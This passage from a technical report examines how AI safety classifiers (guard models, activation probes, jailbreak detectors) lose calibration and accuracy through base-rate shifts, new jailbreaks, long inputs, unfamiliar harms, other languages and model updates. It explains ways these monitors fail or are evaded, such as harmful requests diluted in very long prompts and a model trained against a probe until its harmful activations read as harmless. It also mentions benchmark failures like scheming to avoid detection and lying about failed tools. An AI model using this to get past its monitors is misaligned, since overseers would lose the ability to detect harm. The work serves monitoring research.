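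Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) provide the most thorough counterexample in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They trained six neural networks, one each for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, and tested them on later patients. The test data ran from 2018 to 2021 at one hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at the other, so both periods included the pandemic. All AUROCs stayed above 0.89, and none changed significantly from year to year. Net benefit, which counts the cases caught and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by their harm, did not change significantly either.

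The study's result is less surprising for two reasons. The researchers trained each model on the hospital's own data, so the study tested validity across time but not place. They also scored patients at the end of their stay, when the record was complete, which is easier than predicting an event in advance.

Even so, calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at one, but stayed stable for kidney injury. The authors suspect the labels explain the difference. They identified kidney injury from laboratory values, but sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and coding habits change over time.

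At one of the hospitals, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, its positive predictive value (the share of patients with alerts who had sepsis) would have fallen from 14% to about 10%. The increase in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably came from longer patient records, which gave the model more observations as input.

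This is compatible with a stable net benefit because the alert threshold is low. The sepsis alert fires at a risk of about 2.7%, which implies that a missed case is 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Five more false alarms per 100 patients therefore count as much as about 0.15 missed cases, which is small compared with the 1.7 cases of sepsis among those patients. But this weighting assumes that staff respond to every alert as carefully as before, and by 2021 they would have had 45% more alerts to check.

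## How well calibrated are guard models on release?

Researchers who tested released guard models on public benchmarks found large calibration errors in most of them. A medical logistic regression, by contrast, initially matches the base rate of the data its developers fitted it to, so its calibration errors usually appear later or in other places.

### From two tokens to a probability

A guard model gives its verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing the word, it computes a number called a logit for every token it knows, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. To get a score, the developer keeps only the logits z of the two verdict tokens and calculates

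p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)).

The log-odds of this score is the difference between the two logits. A difference of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* works through this calculation for a guard model that answers "yes" or "no" to a question about the deployer's policy. A request for ways to hurt someone without being caught scores 0.986 under a policy against promoting violence. A request for a scary story about monsters that eat people scores 0.531 under a policy for a children's learning platform. The default threshold is 0.5, so the guard flags both. By the cost formula above, that threshold is right only if the score is a true probability and a missed harmful request is exactly as bad as a false alarm.

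### Why the scores tend to be too extreme

Developers usually train a guard model to minimise −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts this loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Once the model classifies nearly all its training texts correctly, further training can keep lowering the loss just by widening the gap between the logits. The model makes more mistakes on new texts, but the gaps stay wide, so it is overconfident. The underlying language model may add to the problem. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that training on human feedback may harm the calibration of a model's output probabilities.

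In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) blame the single verdict token, because a model that only has to predict one word can learn to rely on a few suspicious phrases. When they revealed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time, the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as such a phrase appeared. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't isolate the token's effect on calibration. They compared two ways of scoring with the same model weights, one of which used a verdict token, but reported only ranking and F1.

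### An independent test of nine guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open guard models on twelve public datasets. All nine could classify responses, and six could also classify prompts. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the first Llama Guard) on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% (HarmBench-Llama) on responses. The paper treats any ECE above 10% as poor.

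Their ECE compares a guard's confidence in the label it chose with how often that label was right, which can hide errors in the underlying scores. Suppose a guard scores 100 requests at 0.9 and another 100 at 0.1, and 80 of the first group but none of the second are harmful. The guard is 90% confident in its labels for both groups and right 90% of the time overall, so this ECE is zero, even though both scores are 0.1 too high.

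Six of the nine guards were overconfident. On one dataset, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge did not show this pattern. Calibration also varied a lot between datasets. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%, and Llama Guard's from 9.0% to 68.1%.

Calibration was much worse on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safeguards. The six guards averaged an ECE of 50.8% on these prompts, while all nine averaged 20.3% on the matching responses. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at least 86.6% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. If the F1 and ECE are both correct, WildGuard must often have been underconfident.

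The results also depended on which model had written the response. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. There were only 33 to 69 responses per model, so some of the variation is noise, but a gap of 39 points is too large for noise alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards do worse when trained on responses from a single model family, as Llama Guard was. But Llama Guard 3, which had similar training, had a higher ECE on Llama 2's responses (27.4%) than on Qwen's (17.1%).

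Some guards also judge the prompt when they should be judging the response. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which is harmless after any prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe responses to safe and unsafe prompts. The share flagged was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts for Qwen3Guard and 31 points higher for WildGuard, but only 0.4 points higher for NemoGuard, which has a separate template for judging responses.

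### Two simple corrections

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T, which the developer chooses using labelled data. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5 without changing any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues used one small dataset, XSTest, to choose T for each guard, then applied it to all the other datasets. On responses, average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points. On prompts, the largest improvement was 2.2 points.

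Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The developer gives the guard a blank input, then divides each label's probability on real inputs by its probability on the blank one. This lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by 199, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. The correction nearly eliminated WildGuard's ECE on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but raised it from 34% to 59% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. On responses, contextual calibration nearly tripled MD-Judge's ECE, to 33.3%. No correction brought any guard's average ECE below 10%.

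Temperature scaling works much better when the labelled data resemble the test data. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used six general-purpose language models as moderators, chose T on half of the items and tested on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best T was between 2.7 and 9.0, and a T of 9 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. A deployer would need labelled data from its own traffic to get a similar benefit.

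### Figures from 2026

Lek and colleagues compared twelve guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and compares how well it can reconstruct them when it assumes the text is safe and when it assumes the text is unsafe. The table gives some of their results. Its last column measures ranking and leaves out the one dataset with no harmful cases.

| Guard | Average ECE | Range across datasets | Area under the precision-recall curve |
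| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% to 16.0% | 0.93 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% to 26.6% | 0.87 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% to 23.8% | 0.93 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% to 27.1% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% to 26.9% | 0.94 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% to 65.4% | 0.81 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but is worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3. In a test by its developers, LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was less than one point lower than Llama Guard 3's. Llama Guard 3 also predicts a verdict token, so predicting one doesn't always lead to a much higher ECE.

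The averages also don't show how confident some of the mistakes were. Llama Guard 4 had an average loss (the −ln p from above) of 1.69, while a guard that gave every text a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69.

ECE figures from different studies are hard to compare. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 7.7% for Llama Guard 3, while Liu and colleagues measured 14.5%. The studies may have given the guard different instructions or calculated ECE differently. Hu, who had no guard of his own in the comparison, found an average ECE of 7.6% for an Aegis guard, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma. Lek and colleagues, by contrast, found Llama Guard 3 better calibrated than WildGuard. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage in Hu's test because each had training data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

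In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also tested their own system, on a different task. ProbGuard reads the first few tokens of a reply and estimates the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe. The researchers set the target values by generating 16 continuations of each opening and using their own judge model to estimate how many were unsafe. After ten tokens, ProbGuard's ECE was between 0.7% and 9.9%, against 23% to 42% for Llama Guard 3. The comparison favours ProbGuard because only ProbGuard was trained to predict this judge's estimates. A low ECE here shows agreement with the judge, which matched the labels of one dataset 94% of the time.

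*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that retraining Llama Guard models to be more robust to changes in wording cut their ECE by 35 to 40%. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, Llama Guard 3 8B still had an ECE of 23% after one version of the retraining and 25% after another.

### Benchmarks contain far more harm than traffic

Harmful prompts make up between 13% and 100% of the prompt datasets that Liu and colleagues used, and about half of Hu's items by design. A general-purpose assistant probably receives a far smaller share. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful. If only the mix of harmful and harmless requests changes, then

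odds of harm in traffic = score / (1 − score) × share harmful / share harmless.

| Score | True probability if 1% of traffic is harmful | True probability if 0.01% is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% |

LLaDA-Guard has this problem built in, because its formula for turning scores into probabilities assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common.

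The table may well exaggerate the calibration error of some guards, because the harmless prompts in benchmarks can be unusually difficult. XSTest's safe prompts are written to resemble unsafe ones, whereas most real requests are about things like homework or code and would get very low scores. A benchmark therefore can't establish how well calibrated a guard is in use, whether its result is good or bad.

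In Hu's results, a model's expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 37% overall, 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 13% overall, 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones. If nearly all traffic were harmless, Llama's ECE would approach 73% and OLMo's would approach 6%, even though OLMo misses 54% of harmful items.

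The share of content that is harmful also affects whether a moderator is worth using. Hu calculated that if 1% of content is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the general-purpose models. If a false alarm counts as 1, OLMo's error rates give a loss of about 0.15 per item, which is worse than the 0.10 from flagging nothing. Llama Guard 3, with 5% false alarms and 34.5% misses in Hu's test, would have a loss of about 0.08.

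### Whose definition of harm?

A guard's measured calibration also depends on the policy used to label the test data. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items in Hu's test, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. A deployer who cares only about those four might consider many of those misses correct.

Careful judges can disagree with a dataset's labels. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the Aegis items, kappa was 0.91 between the two models, but only 0.68 and 0.61 between each model and the dataset's labels. The sample is small, but a guard calibrated to those labels could look miscalibrated to a deployer who shares the two models' judgement.

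Commercial moderation categories raise the same problem. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists tailored legal advice among the categories its moderation model detects. A bank may want its chatbot to avoid giving such advice, but a legal service exists to provide it. The legal service couldn't treat even a perfectly calibrated score for this category as the probability that a text is harmful. It needs labels that follow its own policy to estimate that probability.

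### What providers tell their customers

Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because the services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Customers therefore depend heavily on what the provider tells them. OpenAI tested its current moderation model in September 2024 and noted in an information sheet published in June 2026 that the results don't cover more recent datasets.

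OpenAI's guide warns that custom policies may need recalibration because the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service. The code examples in the guide request "omni-moderation-latest" instead of a dated version. The guide also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block.

Mistral gives almost the same warning about its own scores. It sets its default thresholds at the values that performed best on an internal test set, so they also depend on that set's base rate and labels. In an example for an older version of its guardrails, Mistral sets the thresholds for sexual content and self-harm at 0.1. It uses the same thresholds in its example for the replacement, which runs on a newer model. These are only illustrations, but a developer who copied the old thresholds into the new version would be assuming that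 a score of 0.1 means the same thing in both models.

Neither company's warning gives a date for the next change, a measure of how far scores moved in the last one, or a way to convert old scores into new ones. A provider could measure the movement by running the old and new versions on the same texts. Customers know that their thresholds may stop working, but they have to find out for themselves when scores change and by how much.

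## Which changes in use make safety classifiers worse?

A safety classifier can get worse even if nobody changes it. Its results also depend on the requests it receives, the policy that defines harm and the model it guards, and all of these can change after the developer sets the threshold. Such changes are called drift, and their effect depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example | Ranking | Calibration |
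| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | A news story sets off a wave of attempted attacks | Unchanged | Worse: all probabilities are too low or too high |
| Mix of requests | Users start pasting in whole codebases | Anything from unchanged to useless, depending on how unfamiliar the requests are | Usually worse |
| Meaning of "harmful" | A new policy bans tailored legal advice | Worse | Worse |
| Guarded model | The provider updates the model that a probe reads | Often nearly unchanged, sometimes much worse | Usually worse |

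If only the base rate changes, the ranking and both error rates stay the same, but the PPV changes and the probabilities become wrong, as in the earlier example of a million requests. Outside researchers can rarely observe this. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that privacy restrictions rule out testing on providers' own traffic, and researchers who assemble a dataset largely choose its base rate themselves.

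A change in the mix of requests can make a classifier perform worse even when every request is of a familiar type. Suppose a guard model flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless requests and 5% of harmless questions about computer security. If security questions grow from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate rises from about 0.15% to 0.59%. Scores stay calibrated through this kind of change only if they were already calibrated for each type of request. Requests unlike anything in the training data are a bigger problem, because the classifier may no longer rank them correctly.

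When a policy changes, some texts should be classified differently, but the classifier still gives them the same scores. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of the requests that the old policy banned. If the new policy adds a category that makes up a quarter of all harmful requests, and the classifier catches only 10% of that category, its overall detection rate falls to 70%.

### New jailbreaks

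Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model to detect jailbreaks using the first month's prompts, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The timeline is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered vote counts for 76 distinct jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of the site, then drew ten for each day. Each draw was equally likely to favour jailbreaks with the most net votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known, or those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. A jailbreak entered the timeline only on the day its votes peaked, even if someone had posted it weeks earlier. The other 900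 came from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations.

The data therefore show which jailbreaks were popular, but not how often people used them against a real service. The researchers also inserted randomly chosen harmful requests into nearly all the jailbreaks, so the topics of those requests do not drift. The policy does not drift either, because the researchers assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes.

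To keep up with new jailbreaks, the researchers tried self-training. Each week the current detector labelled all the new prompts, and they trained the next detector on those labels. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining on human labels. Because the false positive rate was fixed, the improvement came from ranking jailbreaks above harmless prompts more reliably, at the strict end of the scale where a working threshold would be. The fixed detector had become somewhat worse at this ranking, unlike EuroSCORE, which lost only its calibration.

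Self-training worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could still label the next week's prompts almost perfectly. It was much less reliable when the researchers trained the first detector on one week of data instead of a month. Self-training then could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, weekly self-training caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while self-training every two months caught 95.5%, the same as never retraining. Retraining with human labels caught at least 99.6% in both cases. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also did not help.

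The self-trained detector misses most attacks of an entirely new kind. Piet and colleagues tested it on two families of machine-generated jailbreaks that were absent from their data, and it caught 9% of one and 12% of the other. If the detector labeled such attacks as harmless, it would then train on those wrong labels. The researchers also built a slower monitor that judges a suspicious prompt by its effect on a model instead of its wording. It caught 40% and 59% of the same two families, but it was less accurate on the ordinary jailbreaks.

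The base rate may matter for self-training too. About one prompt in six in this dataset is a jailbreak, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, over 99% of the prompts the detector labels as jailbreaks are labelled correctly. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, only about 9% would be labelled correctly, and the next detector would learn from ten mislabelled harmless prompts for every real attack. The study assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector. An attacker who could test prompts against it might make it fail much faster than it did here.

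### Longer inputs

A change in the form of requests can worsen a safety classifier more than nine months of new jailbreaks. To measure this effect, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes only on short prompts and conversations, then also tested them on very long prompts that placed a harmless or harmful request among whole codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

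They separated the data in other ways too. The harmless traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. They chose thresholds on the validation set, whose ordinary harmless prompts included no coding requests, but the ordinary harmless prompts in the test set were all coding requests. The test set also included ready-made jailbreaks and attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, neither of which appeared in training or validation. A threshold therefore had to work on data unlike the data used to choose it, as it would in a real product.

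| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
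| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a prompted classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens, so ordinary tokens dilute the score of a harmful request. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the system flags averages above zero. A harmful request of 200 tokens surrounded by 50 ordinary tokens averages 3.8. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request brings the average to only −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a prompt with nothing harmful in it.

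Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts, which have more chances to contain a misleading token. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of raising an alarm. One version of this design flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. A compromise is to average the scores over ten tokens at a time and take the highest average. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe of this kind for further experiments.

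Training on long prompts also worked, which shows that the activations already contained the signal, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A third option is to use the probe for the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, but the uncertainty was large, and most of the differences between such combinations could be due to chance.

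Even with the remedies, the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, although its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. No classifier was best on every test set, so the choice depends on which inputs a product will receive. A developer who measured only short attacks would have seen little difference between the linear probe and the others.

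### Kinds of harm missing from the training data

Guard models are hard to test on new kinds of harm because developers have usually trained them on nearly every known kind. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guards on data that excluded certain kinds of failure to avoid this problem. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the guards on seven of the excluded kinds. They set each threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of safe conversations like those in its training data.

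At that threshold, a guard built on the model Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds, but an average of only 31.3% across the seven new kinds. (The paper's own average of 38.8% also counts the familiar kinds.) The average hides a wide range:

| New kind of failure | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
| Assistant tries to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% |
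| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% |
| Lying about tools that are missing or failed | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% |

The failures at the bottom of the table are ranking errors. Almost every piece of insecure code scored below the most suspicious 1% of safe conversations, so neither recalibrating the scores nor slightly changing the threshold would help. Feng and colleagues also combined five guards, expecting them to disagree about unfamiliar cases. But the guards made much the same mistakes, and the average over the new kinds fell slightly, to 29.5%.

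Adding a measure of a conversation's unfamiliarity worked better. One such measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard's internal activations are from its usual activations on safe conversations. Using both raised the average share of new kinds caught to 39.2%. In a related set of experiments, the smallest guard with such measures matched or beat a guard about 20 times larger without them.

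However, an unfamiliar conversation may be harmless. The researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was unfamiliar to their monitors. The guard alone flagged none of them, while the guard combined with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Both had a false positive rate of 1% on familiar conversations. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data for the distance measure reduced the share flagged to 7.6% without lowering the average share of unsafe conversations caught. A deployer could correct such false alarms quickly, but only after someone noticed them and checked that the conversations were harmless.

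More varied training data helps a guard catch some future failures, but a developer can't assume that it will help against all of them. Commercial guards have much more varied training data, so they might generalise better. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a guard on six of the new kinds of failure and testing it on the seventh. The guard might catch the seventh kind just because it resembles one of the six, so they compared the result with what six guards, each trained on one of the six kinds, caught between them. The guard with varied training did much better on some kinds, such as scheming and hidden tool use, but on most there was little difference.

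### Other languages

The MOOD guard flagged no harmless Swahili, but this doesn't show that it could recognise harmful Swahili, which the benchmark doesn't include. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested eight guard models on conversations in English and ten African languages, including Swahili. They started from questions written by experts in six African countries, such as doctors, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for answering each question, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for six of the guards:

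| Guard | English | African-language conversation, English rules | Conversation and rules both in an African language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |

Classifiers that scored well in English did not always score well in other languages. Of the eight, only PolyGuard, trained on many languages, didn't get worse, and it started from a low score. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard, six times the size of the smaller version, still lost 30 points when the researchers translated both the rules and the conversation.

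Some of the decline may come from the translations. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate, filtered the results with an automatic quality score, and had native speakers check 20 examples in each of four languages. The English and African-language test sets also contain different selections of conversations. F1 doesn't show whether a guard missed more harm or raised more false alarms, and these need different corrections. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the two error rates separately for each language for this reason, and warns that a guard that does well in English can do much worse in languages where its training never tested the boundary between safe and unsafe.

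Language matters less in some other results. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations. But the annotators judged the models' answers, not the scores of separate guards, and a model could refuse well in a language that its guard handles badly.

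### Other rules

Using a classifier in another country can change the rules it has to apply as well as the language. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines in 13 jurisdictions and generated test requests that break or follow them. "Plain" requests break a rule openly, while "disguised" ones put the same intent into professional or bureaucratic language. The table compares classifiers' F1 scores on these requests with their average scores on six existing multilingual benchmarks, which use general categories of harm.

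| Guard | Existing benchmarks | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, given the rule | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

OpenAI's model flagged only about 1% of the plain requests that broke a rule. Some of the rules concern how organisations develop and deploy AI, which is outside the categories of an ordinary content filter. Many of the low scores may therefore be correct by OpenAI's definition, even though they are wrong by the regulators' definition. The sepsis model had the same problem when Dutta and colleagues changed the definition of sepsis.

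The strong result for gpt-oss-safeguard suggests that a guard that reads the policy can adapt to new rules without retraining. But the comparison favors it, because Zhao and colleagues gave it the specific rule that applied to each request, while a working system would have to search the whole policy for that rule. gpt-oss-safeguard also flagged 27% of the harmless plain requests, compared with 6% for Qwen3Guard. The labels are uncertain too, because five language models decided them and human annotators agreed with the results 81.6% of the time on average.

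Rules also change within one country, and Zhao and colleagues note that their results apply only to the versions of the rules they used. They describe applying a guard to an entirely new regulatory system as an open problem. Sometimes the guard's developer changes the policy. Shire and Kim excluded successive versions of Llama Guard from their study of model updates because Meta had changed the harm categories along with the model. A deployer who installs a newer guard may therefore unintentionally adopt a new definition of harm.

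### Updates to the guarded model

When a provider updates the guarded model, a guard that reads text receives replies in a new style. This can affect the guard's calibration a lot. The first Llama Guard, for example, was better calibrated on some models' responses than on others'. An update affects a probe more directly, because a probe reads the model's activations, and the same prompt now produces different ones.

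*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most severe failure. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text, then slightly altered the embeddings without changing the classifier. Its AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance, but its average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. Of its wrong answers, 72% had a confidence above 0.8. The classifier's confidence depends on how far a score is from the decision boundary, and altering an embedding can push its score far onto the wrong side.

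Sahoo and colleagues simulated drift by adding artificial noise to the embeddings instead of testing a real model update, and they warn in an appendix that real updates may behave differently. The noise seems to have been much larger than they suggest. They describe the amount that ruined the classifier as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of at least 896 coordinates. That gives the noise a typical total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which would rotate an embedding of length 1 by about 31°. They also report a collapse after shifting every embedding by the same small vector. This is hard to explain, because such a shift changes all scores by nearly the same amount and should hardly affect the ranking. The experiment shows that a broken classifier can stay confident, but it gives little evidence about how often updates break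 one.

Tests on actual changes to models had more mixed results. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four purposes on two open models, then changed the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes, running 2,520 tests in total. Some changes were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run. The others were fine-tuning with small sets of added weights.

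| | Quantisation | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | 2% of tests | 43% to 54% of tests |
| AUROC ended below 0.70 | None | 14% of tests |

The difference makes sense because quantisation is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The frequency of large drops also depended on the probe's purpose. They occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests and 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC understated the damage at strict thresholds. For the probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median fall in detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was ten percentage points.

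The changed models usually still contained the information the probes had used. In a smaller check, Duan trained new probes on these models, and they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to a direction in the activations that the old probes did not measure.

Duan made these changes himself, whereas Shire and Kim used models that developers had released. They made 18 comparisons, each between an older and a newer version or stage of training. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on the older model, the rate at least doubled on the newer model in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The one where it fell is the most worrying for safety. When Mistral updated a 7B chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator would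 have seen fewer alerts and might have mistaken this for an improvement.

A shift in the scores can raise false alarms without changing the scores' order. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold set for 1% false alarms lies about 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score by one standard deviation, about 9% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold, while the AUROC is unchanged. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for most of the change in false alarms, and that changes in the average alone explained less.

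Ranking got worse in about half of Duan's fine-tuning tests but hardly changed in Shire and Kim's main comparisons. Differences between the probes may explain some of this gap. Duan trained each probe on at most 1,000 examples and tested six layers of the model, including some where the probe worked less well. Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts and the layer that had worked best before the update. At other layers in their study, AUROC fell more, by up to 0.11.

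Some model updates disrupt probes more than others. In Shire and Kim's results, the later steps in training two chat models changed the false positive rate by less than a quarter. After brief fine-tuning on a safety dataset, however, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after equally brief fine-tuning on general instructions. Duan's probes for harmful requests also got worse mainly after safety training. An update intended to make a model safer may therefore be especially likely to disrupt the probe that monitors it.

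The most direct way to break a probe is to train the guarded model against it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained a model against a fixed probe, and the activations for harmful text crossed to the side of the probe's boundary that it treats as harmless. When they instead refitted the probe after each update, its direction turned by up to about 90°, but it could still detect harmful text.

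## How can drift be noticed when true labels are scarce?

The direct way to detect drift is to compare a classifier's scores with correct labels on recent traffic. But when harm is rare, nearly all of the labeling work goes into harmless requests.

### How many labels an audit needs

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. If one in 10,000 requests that a classifier passes is harmful, finding 100 harmful ones would take about 1,000,000 random reviews. At 30 seconds each, that is more than four years of full-time work for one person. The estimate would still be rough, because chance alone can move a count of 100 by about 20% in either direction.

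A team that reads fewer requests may find no harmful ones, but that result still puts an upper limit on the harmful rate. If a share p of requests is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen requests include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 reviews without a harmful request, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 reviews without a harmful request. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size has only a 5% chance of containing none.

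### Reading more of the high scores

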